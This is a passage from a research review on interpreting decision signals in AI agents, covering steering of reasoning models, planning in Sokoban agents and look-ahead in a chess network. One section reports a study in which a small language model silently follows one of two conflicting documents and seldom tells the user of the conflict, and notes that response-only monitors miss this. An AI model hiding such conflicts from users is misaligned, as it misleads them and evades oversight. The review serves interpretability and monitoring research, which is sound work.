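| BFCL, towards a call | 53% | 27% |

If the reasoning had no influence, we might expect steering to work about as well without it. But reasoning gave the vector many more tokens to act on, which could also explain the difference.

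The choice of model may explain part of the contrast with the grid world. Esakkiraja and colleagues left gpt-oss-20b out of their steering tests because it routes each token through only some of its components, which they thought called for a different technique. Cox and colleagues did steer that model, but with negligible effect. The grid-world result may therefore reflect the difficulty of steering gpt-oss-20b more than how agents choose their moves.

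### Hidden commitment to one source

A model can also favour one source without telling the user that another disagrees. Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, gave small language models a question and two documents with incompatible answers, such as 1996 and 1989 for the release of the first Pokémon game. In a 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen, they found a direction in the model's activity that predicted which document the answer would follow with an AUC of 0.994. The direction still predicted this after they swapped the order of the documents, so it was not simply tracking position.

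Without steering, the model followed the second document in 51.5% of 200 trials. Steering towards that document raised its share of the clear answers to 74.7%, and steering away lowered it to 32.2%. Steering in random directions left it between 51.0% and 52.3%. Steering towards the document switched 41 answers in the intended direction and 1 in the opposite direction, while steering away switched 35 and 1. In a second model, Gemma 3 1B, steering changed the source in only 28 of 960 trials, compared with 2 for a random direction.

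This is good evidence that the direction influences the choice of source, but weaker evidence that the model commits to a choice early. The signal was clearest around the answer and much weaker at the end of the prompt, so it could partly reflect the words the model was about to write.

Whether the model mentioned the disagreement depended on a different signal, which was easiest to read in a later layer just before the response began. Even when the prompt asked the model to point out conflicts, it did so in only 35.3% of responses. Assefa and Cho steered the model towards disclosure in 109 cases where it had not mentioned the conflict. Their most effective method, which combined two directions, made it acknowledge the conflict in 46. A monitor that reads only the response would miss many of the model's choices of source, and reading only those choices would not show whether the model had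 warned the user.

### A procedure for testing a decision signal

These experiments suggest four checks for anyone who has found a signal that predicts an agent's decision.

1. Compare the edit with a random one of the same size, applied to the same layer and tokens. Without this control, the 3.6% success rate in the grid world could have passed for a small effect. A failed edit also needs a positive control, meaning an edit known to change the agent's behaviour, as some edits to the plans of Sokoban agents do.

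2. Compare edits at the same position in the reasoning. In the grid world, the model resisted the inserted sentence more when it was more confident, but confidence also rose as the reasoning went on. Adjusting for position reduced the correlation between confidence and switching from −0.42 to −0.18. To test commitment, researchers should therefore compare traces that have settled with others that have not, at the same distance from the start.

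3. Count changes to the intended decision separately from other changes. Skipping a component of gpt-oss-20b changed more moves than replacing the whole window did, but only the replacement was designed to produce a particular move. The colliculus experiment met a stricter version of this test, because the researchers had predicted changes in speed and sensitivity as well as in the choice.

4. Edit the text and the activity in the same decisions, and then separate their effects. Researchers could copy the reasoning from a steered run into an unsteered one and force an answer. If the decision still flips, the text is enough to carry the effect. They could also steer the model while holding its original reasoning fixed. A flip there would show that the activity can change the decision without changing the text.

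## Plans inside recurrent agents that play Sokoban

Researchers could seldom make the grid-world agent choose a particular move by editing its activity. They have had more success with agents that play Sokoban. They can read these agents' plans dozens of moves ahead and edit them to change the agent's route. They also know a good deal about how one of these networks builds its plans.

### Why Sokoban rewards thinking first

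Most levels in this research have a playable area of 8 × 8 squares, with some walls, four boxes and four targets. The player moves up, down, left or right, and pushes a box by walking into it. Because the player cannot pull, a box in a corner is stuck there, and a box against an outer wall can slide along the wall but never leave it. Even a push onto a target can be a mistake if the box then blocks the only route for another box. The agent may keep moving boxes long after such a mistake has made the level impossible.

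The agent needs time to work out a route before it makes a push that it cannot undo. It doesn't need to gather information, because it sees the whole board at every step.

### An agent with no built-in search

Many game-playing programs use a model of the rules to search through possible moves. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) tested whether a network with neither a model nor a search procedure could learn to plan from rewards alone. Most later research on planning in Sokoban agents builds on their design, the Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC).

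Like the agents that watched moving dots, the network has LSTM units, but here they form a grid that matches the board. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square. When a layer updates, the new numbers for a square depend mainly on the existing ones at that square and its eight neighbours, and the layer uses the same weights everywhere on the board. The standard version stacks three layers and runs the stack three times (three ticks) before each move, for a total of nine layers of computation in sequence. The stored numbers carry over to the next move, so the network can continue an unfinished computation.

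After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of test levels from the easiest set. A large network without recurrence solved 96%, and an agent with built-in machinery for simulating future moves solved 84%. Guez and colleagues also held trained agents still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network went on updating. The wait improved the DRC's performance on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%, but did not help a simpler LSTM agent. The board did not change during the wait, so the improvement came from extra computation rather than new evidence.

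Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from little data and make good use of extra time, and the DRC did all three. But a network that relied on rules of thumb might also benefit from extra time, for instance because information needs several ticks to spread across the board. To establish that the agent represents and evaluates future actions, researchers need to look inside it.

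### Reading a plan square by square

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for plans inside a DRC agent. They required evidence that the agent forms plans, evaluates their likely consequences and acts on them.

The researchers trained two kinds of probe, which make a prediction for every square on the board. One predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, and the other predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Both can also predict that this will never happen. The probes predict what the agent will do, whether or not it solves the level.

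Each probe reads only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for a given square. With five possible answers, it has 5 × 32 = 160 weights, too few to solve the puzzle on its own. Similar probes that read the board instead of the network's activity did much worse. Adding the activity from the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network seems to store its plan for each square at the matching place in its own grid. When the predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they mostly join up into routes from boxes to targets.

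To watch plans form, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation in each. The probes predicted its later behaviour better as the ticks passed. In individual levels, routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. Sometimes the network began with a direct route that was impossible, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. Bush and colleagues take these revisions as signs that the agent evaluates its plans. But the revisions are selected examples, and a changed route does not prove that the network predicted where the original would lead.

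Probes may be able to predict what an agent will do even if the agent has no plan. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports that probes could decode the positions of simulated foraging agents up to 50 to 100 steps ahead. But those agents frequently returned to the origin of their arena, so habit alone might explain the result. The evidence for planning in Sokoban is stronger because researchers could change what the agent did by editing its internal representation of the future.

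### Making the agent follow another plan

Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it could push the last box along a short or a long route. Left alone, it took the shorter option. They then added vectors from the probes to the network's activity, marking the squares on the short route as "never" and giving a direction at the start of the long one. They counted the edit as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route:

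| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe vectors | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 32% | 31% | 4% |

The random vectors, which were similar in size, varied widely in success but on average did much worse than the probe vectors. The edits gave a direction only at the start of the long route, and the agent had to work out the rest. This would be hard to explain if the arrows merely recorded a decision the network had made elsewhere.

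The researchers had designed these simple levels by hand. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC agent and tested edits on difficult standard levels. Their probe for box movements predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened. When they edited the planned direction at a box's current square, the agent followed the edit 49% of the time. When they tried all three alternative directions, at least one worked in 82.5% of cases.

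The edits tended to fail when the new push would have left a box stuck, for instance against a wall that it later had to leave. The network may have detected the dead end and rejected the edit, or the edit may have conflicted with the original plan, which was still in place in the neighbouring squares. When the researchers imposed a poor plan and then stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it. The agent can therefore revise a plan that is controlling its moves, so finding a complete plan does not mean that the agent has committed to it.

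### Pacing to gain time

Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed that extra time at the start helps the agent. Standing still for six steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. On levels it could solve only with this extra time, the agent pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it started moving immediately.

The agent also sometimes gained time by walking in a cycle, returning to where it had started without touching a box. The researchers call this *pacing*. The agent loses 0.1 points per move, but earns 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box on a target. A four-step cycle loses 0.4 points and gives the network 12 more ticks. Even ignoring the points for individual boxes, the cycle is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than 4 percentage points. Training on reward can therefore favour pacing when the agent's plan is still poor.

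Pacing might also have been an accident, so the researchers tested it in several ways. In 13,702 cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most began within the first five steps, when the agent has had little time to plan. On hard levels, they compared the plans during cycles with plans at the same step of other episodes. They scored the plans with F1, which is high only if the probe finds most of the real pushes and predicts few false ones:

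| | Cycles | Other steps |
|---|---|---|
| F1 at the start | 51% | 68% |
| Gain in F1 per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth of the plan per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

Plans were worse when cycles began and improved 60% faster during them. This fits the theory, but worse plans also have more room to improve, so the comparison is not conclusive.

Changing the time available gave better evidence. When the researchers made the agent stand still for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. In another test, they stopped the agent just before a cycle and held it still for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then made the same moves as it would have made after the cycle, for at least 30 steps. Walking in a circle and standing still have little in common except the extra time, so the time was probably what mattered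 in those levels.

Finally, the researchers trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. If agents pace to gain time, these agents should stand still instead. As the penalty for standing still fell from 0.1 to 0.05 points, the agents did it more often, while the total number of steps spent pacing or standing still stayed roughly constant. Some cycles remained, and the researchers suspect that a small share of them are accidental.

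An agent can also continue planning while it makes useful moves. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent Sokoban agents that passed through their layers only once per move. An agent with four layers had a more complete plan at first than an agent with two, but the smaller agent caught up over the next few moves and performed almost as well. An observer who looks for a decision within a single move could therefore miss planning that the agent spreads over several moves.

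### How the network extends a path

Probes can locate a plan without showing how the network builds it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of this process to individual weights in the network from the 2024 study. They examined its *channels*. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board, and a channel is one of those numbers across all the squares, so the network has 96 channels.

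Fifty-nine of these channels were identified as *path channels*, which store the directions in which the agent or a box will move from each square. Erasing what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 58%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41%, so their larger effect isn't only due to their number.

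Some path channels hold moves due within about ten steps, and others hold moves further away. This lets the agent plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The direction of the later push stays in a long-term channel until the agent has made the earlier push, then transfers to a short-term channel.

The network lengthens a path using small patterns of weights called *plan-extension kernels*. A forward kernel for "right" activates the square to the right of an active one, which continues a path away from a box. A backward kernel for "right" activates the square to the left, which traces a path back from a target. Other kernels add turns.

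The simplified example below has a box at the top left and a target at T. The arrows show planned pushes, and # marks a wall. The diagram omits the squares where the player would stand.

```
Tick 1        Tick 2        Tick 3

→ . . .       → → . ↓       → → → ↓
# # # ↓       # # # ↓       # # # ↓
# # # T       # # # T       # # # T
```

At tick 1, the network marks a push to the right from the box's square and a push down into the target. At tick 2, the path from the box grows one square to the right and the path from the target grows one square up. At tick 3, another push to the right joins the two paths. Planning the five pushes takes three ticks, whereas extending the path from one end would take five. The real network can extend a path by more than one square per tick because each of its layers applies its own kernels.

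Negative values at walls and targets stop the kernels from extending paths through those squares. These values can also spread back along a path and erase it, which lets the network abandon a dead end. In one level, a path growing back from the target went straight at a fork, later turned, and hit a wall. The negative value at the wall spread back and weakened that branch, which allowed the other branch to grow until it met the path from the box.

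To test this explanation, Taufeeque and colleagues made the values at the wall positive, and the network tried to continue the path through the wall. They then made the same kind of edit at similar moments in 512 levels, which prevented the path from fading in 85% of cases in the long-term channels and 49% in the short-term ones, where negative values also have other functions. This is better evidence of evaluation than the examples of revised routes because it shows how an obstacle further along a route makes the network less likely to choose that route.

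### How one path wins

When several routes for a box remain open, different directions at the same square suppress one another in the short-term channels, so a small lead grows until one direction remains. In one test level, a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were about equally active at first, but the slightly stronger one took over within the next two steps. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

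The network does not always choose the shorter path. In another level, one route to the target was 13 squares long and the other was 7. The researchers started the network with both routes partly drawn, each two squares short of completion. It completed both and chose the longer one, which had arrived with a stronger signal. When they left three squares undrawn on the longer route and two on the shorter one, the network chose the shorter. It tends to choose whichever path connects first, and it usually finds short routes because they take less time to draw.

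In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues could not find a representation of the value of each plan. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not generate several plans and select the one with the highest predicted value. The later paper suggests that the strength of a path serves as a rough value. Targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and it determines which path survives, but it does not account for extra moves. The agent therefore evaluates possible routes through competition between pieces of path instead of explicitly comparing finished plans.

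The researchers found the same kinds of channels, kernels and competition in four more DRC networks they had trained from different random starting points. Other network designs may plan differently. Even in this network, they cannot yet explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan.

### Building a plan and adding up evidence

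A path in this network behaves in some respects like a decision variable. It strengthens over time, competes with alternatives and eventually settles. Some models of perceptual decisions also include mutual suppression between options, so a recording of two competing path channels might look much like a recording of two groups of neurons that favour different targets.

A monkey watching moving dots gets more evidence about them the longer it watches, but the Sokoban agent gets no new evidence from looking again at the same board. The agent can therefore deliberate and plan without integrating evidence.

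The order of the steps also matters when building a path, unlike when computing a sum. In the small example above, the network cannot place the middle of the path until it has extended one of the ends. If the network were interrupted, its partial path might contain a sensible first push but no way to reach the target, whereas a partial sum would already favour one answer.

An agent may settle on a wrong path, and it may still be able to change a path after settling on it. *Hierarchical reasoning models* are small recurrent networks that solve puzzles by repeatedly updating an internal state. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports that such a model keeps the first stable state it reaches, even when that state corresponds to a false solution. Bush and colleagues give examples of the Sokoban agent adapting its plans when walls appear or disappear during a level.

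These examples suggest a counterpart to the test with clicks in rats. Researchers could add or remove a wall at random ticks, some before one path had won the competition and some after, and measure how often the agent changed its route. If changing the wall no longer affected the route once a path had won, that would be evidence of commitment. Researchers would need to change the wall before the agent's next irreversible push, because such a push can rule out alternatives that the network would still have switched to.

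Whether the process is gradual may depend on the puzzle as well as the network. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a model made one dominant correction and then small adjustments when solving mazes, but refined its Sudoku answers gradually. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026) likewise found the clearest change at the first step in mazes and a slower decline over several steps in Sudoku. These models output whole solutions instead of acting move by move, so the results do not show how abruptly a Sokoban agent decides.

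### The search for a bound

The DRC studies do not show that the agent stops planning at a bound. It has to act after every three ticks, whether or not its plan is complete. It can delay a push by pacing, and it tends to start pacing when its plan is poor, but this does not mean that it stops pacing when the plan reaches a fixed level. To test for a bound, researchers could measure the strength of the leading path at the end of each pacing cycle. If there is a bound, this value should be similar after short and long cycles, as the firing rate in LIP reaches a common level before quick and slow responses.

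The closest thing to a bound is one that designers built in. Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Actor*, trained an agent that repeatedly applies the same block of layers before each Sokoban move, up to 16 times. It stops when one more loop barely changes the probabilities of its possible moves:

Σ pₖ₋₁(a) · log[pₖ₋₁(a) / pₖ(a)] < τ

Here pₖ(a) is the probability of move a after loop k, and τ is a threshold that the researchers set in advance. If the probabilities of two moves change from 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.80 and 0.20, the sum is 0.10. If they change only to 0.62 and 0.38, the sum is about 0.001. With a threshold of 0.01, the agent would continue in the first case and stop in the second.

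This stopping rule differs from the bound in the drift-diffusion model, which depends on how strongly the evidence favours an option. The looped agent can stop while almost evenly divided between two moves, provided the division is stable, and it could continue with a strong preference that is still changing.

The plan improves from loop to loop. Between the first and sixteenth loops, a probe's accuracy at predicting the next push in an optimal solution rose from 50% to 75%. Accuracy for the fourth push rose from 30% to 45%, but for the sixteenth push only from 27% to 30%. The extra loops therefore mostly improved the near part of the plan. Unlike the DRC, this agent carries nothing over from one move to the next, so it has to rebuild its plan before each move.

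The number of loops behaves somewhat like a response time. In levels that the agent solved, the average rose from 6 loops when one push remained to more than 10 when 19 remained. In levels it failed, the number of loops had no meaningful relation to the number of pushes. Even in the solved levels, the agent may have used more loops because it had a longer route to work out rather than because the choice between moves was closer, much as the language models wrote more when they had more letters to count.

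Rusch and colleagues also trained agents that always used the same number of loops. Agents with 4 or 8 loops played substantially worse than the agent that could stop early, but one with 16 loops played just as well. The stopping rule therefore saved computation but did not improve play. Because the researchers imposed the rule, it is not evidence that recurrent planners learn a bound on their own.

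## Look-ahead in chess networks

The Sokoban agents can improve a plan over many ticks or loops. When the chess network in Leela Chess Zero runs without its search program, it makes only one pass through 15 different layers, so any look-ahead has to happen within that pass.

### The network and the engine

In the full engine, the network guides the search with two outputs. The *policy* output gives each legal move a probability, which the search uses to choose which moves to explore first. The *value* output estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss in each position the search reaches. The engine then plays the move that the search visited most often. Leela's developers train the policy output to match each move's share of visits in the search.

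Researchers testing for look-ahead inside the network turn off the search and use the policy's top-ranked move. The network still plays well. A bot using only the policy output of a slightly smaller Leela network reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

The network handles each of the 64 squares as a language model handles a token, so every square has its own activity at every layer. The probability of a move depends directly on the final activity at just two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Researchers can therefore look for information about a future move at the squares it involves.

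### Positions that call for look-ahead

A chess network could find good moves without look-ahead by learning that certain patterns, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, usually lead to an advantage. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for positions where such rules of thumb would probably fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning line. They kept a puzzle only if a much smaller Leela network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at most 10%, the large network gave each at least 50%, and the opponent's reply was easy to predict. About 22,500 remained.

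In one of these, White moves a knight to g6 with check, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates with a rook move to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each side's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, its activity at h4 should affect whether it chooses the knight move, even though the knight never goes there.

They tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as removing a pawn, that ruined the winning move according to the large network's evaluation but barely changed the small network's output. They then copied activity from the altered board into a run on the original board, one square and one layer at a time. At layer 10 (counting from 0), copying the activity at the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability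 from 50% to 13%. Copying the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's target, lowered the log odds by only 0.55, enough to take 50% to 37%.

The important square was the altered square in the early layers, the target of the third move in the middle layers, and the target of the first move in the last layers.

### From a future move to the present one

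Each layer has 24 *attention heads*, which carry information between squares. Each head has 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares, which set how much one square draws on the other. One head in layer 12, L12H12, often gave a large weight to the link from the third move's target to the first move's target. Setting this one weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

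Other heads seem to compute the consequences of the future move. Jenner and colleagues found heads whose weights follow the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. In puzzles with more than three moves, they cut the links out of the third move's target square only in the heads that matched the piece making that move. This lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Cutting the same links in heads for other pieces had little effect.

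They also trained a probe to find the third move's target square given the first move's, and it was right 92% of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself. The 92% applies to puzzles that the network solves and in which the line is nearly forced, where a later move is easiest to predict.

These results come close to planning in the strict sense. The network represents a future move, processes some of its consequences, and uses the result to choose its present move. But Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines. Their selection of puzzles also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. In the other puzzles, the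 effects were weaker and the single link in L12H12 mattered less than the rest of the head.

### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the seventh move of a line, which is the player's fourth. Probes were less accurate for more distant moves. Accuracy for the seventh move was low but still higher than for a random network, and Cruz suggests that this move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

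How far ahead the network looks depends heavily on the position. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Patching the fifth move's target square had a strong effect when the opponent's two replies both captured the piece that had just moved. It had almost no effect when the fifth move itself captured a piece that the opponent had just moved. Head L12H12 was important when the opponent captured the first piece and the third move went elsewhere. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. Some heads also behaved differently when checkmate was near. A detector built on one head would therefore work only for some kinds of position.

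Cruz also reports that the network considers more than one line. In a set of 609 puzzles, disturbing the squares that belonged to one line often made the network choose the first move of the alternative, as one would expect if it had examined both. However, a network that rates two moves highly will turn to the second when its rating of the first drops, whatever the reason for the second move's high rating. The switch alone is therefore weak evidence that the network had looked ahead along both lines.

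### A favourite move at every layer

None of this shows which move the network favors partway through its layers. To find out, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the logit lens, which Li and colleagues used on language models. To read layer 8, for example, they zeroed out everything that layers 9 to 14 would add, kept the rescaling that those layers apply, and passed the result to the policy output to get a probability for each move.

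The readings make sense as chess. In a tournament between the layers, the playing-strength rating rose from 609 at layer 0 to 1,082 at layer 10, 1,670 at layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network, with most of the improvement in the last few layers.

The ranking of the moves had almost no correlation with the final ranking until around layer 12. The probabilities were about as spread out in early layers as in late ones, so the network was not just becoming more confident in the same moves. In the knight puzzle, it gave a rook move to c4 a probability of 69% at layer 4. The winning knight move first led at layer 9, with 15%. It rose to 53% at layer 12, fell to 33% at layer 13, and finished at 71%, while the rook move ended below 1%.

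### A winning move that loses its lead

In other puzzles, the correct move led at some layer but not at the end. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. In one of them, Black can force checkmate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen, and every other move loses:

| Layer | Queen takes f1 (wins) | Queen takes h2 (loses) | Queen to c8 (loses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.0% |
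| 6 | 47.9% | 31.0% | 0.0% |
| 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Output | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% |

The early lead is not evidence of look-ahead. At layer 0, the four possible queen captures together had 98% of the probability, so the network was probably just favouring captures. Layer 12 is more interesting because the winning capture became much more probable than the losing ones. An observer who read only that layer would have predicted the winning move with 88% confidence, but the network played a retreat.

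Sandmann and colleagues ran Jenner and colleagues' tests on 8,648 forgotten puzzles to find out whether look-ahead had failed in them. They chose puzzles in which the network finds each of the player's later moves once the earlier ones have been played. Patching gave the same pattern as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

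Showing that look-ahead had put the correct move in the lead is harder. The researchers tested this on 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still led at layer 13. Cutting the link in L12H12 removed the correct move's lead in 29.9% of these puzzles, while cutting the most heavily weighted other link in that head did so in 5.8%. When they also cut the corresponding link in a second head, the figure rose to 44.4%, against 7.5% for the comparison. The 29.9% and 44.4% are minimum estimates because the information can take other routes. Even so, the correct move may have led in many of the puzzles for a simpler reason, such as being a capture or a check.

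A standard causal test may not be enough for a monitor, as the position in the table shows. Cutting the link in L12H12 lowered the final probability of the winning capture from 5.8% to 1.0%, so look-ahead influenced the output. It did not determine the move, however, because the network would have chosen queen to c8 either way. Even with the controls that any intervention needs, an observer has to check whether the chosen move changes, not only whether the move probabilities do.

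### A preference for safe play

Most forgotten solutions are bold. In this set, 87.3% of the winning lines involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of the puzzles the network chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a *prior*, meaning a learned tendency that suits most positions but not these. To measure it, they used scores for features such as king safety from Stockfish 8, an older engine with hand-written rules, and calculated how each layer's preferences would change them:

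Δc = Σ p(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)]

Here p(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m, and c is the score. If a layer gives 60% to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 40% to one that worsens it by 5, Δc is 4. Early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent. Late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

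The researchers then steered the activity at layer 13 so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats. This raised the share of 10,000 general puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, well above the result for steering in random directions. The best setting solved 519 puzzles that the original network had failed, but failed 129 that it had solved. On the separate set of forgotten puzzles, it recovered 71.7%.

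This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the errors. It is weaker evidence that steering only uncovered solutions the network had already found, because steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward bold moves, so any push towards boldness should help. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether their directions just promoted captures, checks and sacrifices. Directions that tracked such moves did tend to steer better, but three of the four safety-related directions worked better than this tendency predicted. It is still unknown how the network implements the preference.

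When the researchers ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so training on these positions would have discouraged the mistakes. But such positions probably never came up in training, and the network seems to have applied a habit that works in ordinary games.

The full engine can often correct the error, at a cost. At each step, its search follows the move with the highest value of

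Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result found so far after that move, P is its policy probability, n is the number of visits to it, N is the number of visits to all moves from that position, and c sets how much the engine explores. In the position above, the second term starts out more than six times as large for queen to c8 as for the winning capture, so the engine has to search longer before good results raise the capture's Q.

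Sandmann and colleagues point to similar overrides in language models, where false examples in the prompt or a tendency to agree with the user can displace a correct answer that is readable at a middle layer. It is not yet known whether this also happens to solutions that a language model computes step by step, as in mathematics.

### Can the middle layers mislead?

The policy output was trained to decode the last layer, and nothing in training required the middle layers to store their results in the same form. A move could seem to have no support at layer 6 because the information is there in a form that the output cannot decode. The output can also show support for a move that the network has not yet analysed, because its probabilities always add up to 100% and some move must therefore rank highest. In the position above, the reading taken before the first layer gave 41% to a losing rook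 move. The squares had not yet exchanged any information, so this number cannot reflect an analysis of the position.

Reading many layers also makes it more likely that the correct move will lead in at least one of them by chance. If it had an independent 5% chance of leading at each of the 14 layers before the last, it would lead at least once in 51% of puzzles. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring layers are similar, but a brief lead at one layer is still poor evidence that the network had solved the puzzle.

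Researchers could instead train a separate converter for each layer, but the usual converters learn to reproduce the network's final output, so they would tend to hide the disagreements that matter here. Sandmann and colleagues' method avoids this because it requires no training. It does require choosing which constant terms to keep from the later layers, but changing how one group of these terms was treated altered the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. The steady rise in playing strength is further evidence that the readings are meaningful on average. A reading for a single position needs support from patching or another intervention.

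The value output gives another reason not to treat a middle-layer lead as a solution that the network reached and then discarded. It uses the same final activity as the policy, and it gave Black a 1.4% chance of winning in the position above. After the researchers played the winning capture, the estimate rose to 99.8%. Neither output showed the win in the original position, although the network could detect it one move later.

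### Why depth is not time

In the knight puzzle, the winning move's probability rose from 1% at layer 5 to 71% at the output, with one dip near the end. Plotted against depth, this looks much like a decision variable climbing towards a bound, although no new evidence arrived between layers. An accumulator also treats each new sample in much the same way, whereas Leela's layers do different jobs. Layer 12 contains a head that brings back information about a future move, and the last layer often reverses the result.

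The changes in the leading move are closer to deliberation, but it is hard to tell when in the forward pass the network commits to a move. In the forgotten puzzle above, the leading move last changed in the final layer. That layer has an attention stage followed by a stage that processes each square separately, and in 63.4% of forgotten puzzles the correct move still led after the attention stage. A monitor that read the leading move at that point would have mispredicted the network's output in those puzzles.

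The network also shows no sign of a decision bound, because it cannot stop early. It uses 15 layers for both an obvious recapture and a difficult sacrifice, so it has no response time that could show which decision was harder.

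## Where the comparison with brains breaks down

A drift-diffusion model has little to describe in the chess network, even when the network's preferences happen to trace the right curve. The model's assumptions hold fairly well for a monkey watching moving dots, but artificial systems meet only some of them:

| | Monkey watching dots | Recurrent agent watching dots | Sokoban agent | Chess network | Reasoning model answering a question |
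|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence arrives over time | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only through tools or new messages |
| Past evidence survives only in memory | Yes | Yes, beyond four frames | No | No | No |
| The system itself is noisy | Yes | Little, but the dots are | Little | No | Mainly through word sampling |
| Waiting has a cost | Yes | Yes | Yes | It can't wait | Depends on training |

### Evidence that arrives over time

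In the dot task, watching longer helps because each moment brings a new sample. In the drift-diffusion model, the signal-to-noise ratio after time t is (μ/σ)√t, so watching four times as long doubles it. Researchers can therefore compare a subject's accuracy with a definite curve.

No such curve applies when the whole problem is in the prompt. Extra time then helps only if the model needs more steps of computation, and its accuracy might stay flat through 500 tokens of algebra and then jump within the next 20. The model's mistakes also have a different source. A monkey may misjudge weak motion because it got unlucky samples, and watching longer would tend to correct the error. Qwen3-8B nearly always recommended walking to the car wash, and an error that consistent would not average out if the model reread the same question.

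Some language-model agents receive evidence over time, for instance from web searches or programs they run. An integration kernel with one weight per result makes sense for them. However, these agents choose what to look up, so an agent that leans towards A may search for support for A. In the standard drift-diffusion model, the next sample doesn't depend on the current leaning.

### Memory for past evidence

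A monkey can't look again at dots that have disappeared, but it doesn't need to remember them all, because a running total is enough to make the best choice. Neuroscientists therefore look for a single quantity that builds up.

Nearly all language models are *transformers*, which use attention to draw on any earlier token. A transformer could add up the evidence only when it has to answer, without keeping a running total. If a probe finds no running total midway, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model does not integrate. But a model that can look back at all the evidence may still weight it unevenly, as the direct answers in the letter-counting task showed.

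Unlike a brain, a transformer also has no way to store a random choice that it never wrote down, because it carries forward only the text and the activations it computed from that text.

### Where the noise comes from

If the noise σ in the drift-diffusion model is 0, the decision variable always climbs straight to the correct bound in time A/μ. Noise accounts for the errors and the spread of response times at a given level of difficulty. Some of it arises in the monkey's own neurons, so the monkey may choose differently when it sees exactly the same dots twice.

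A language model's internal computation is almost perfectly repeatable. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Most of the variation between runs comes from this sampling. Setting the temperature to 0 largely removes it by making the software always pick the most probable token.

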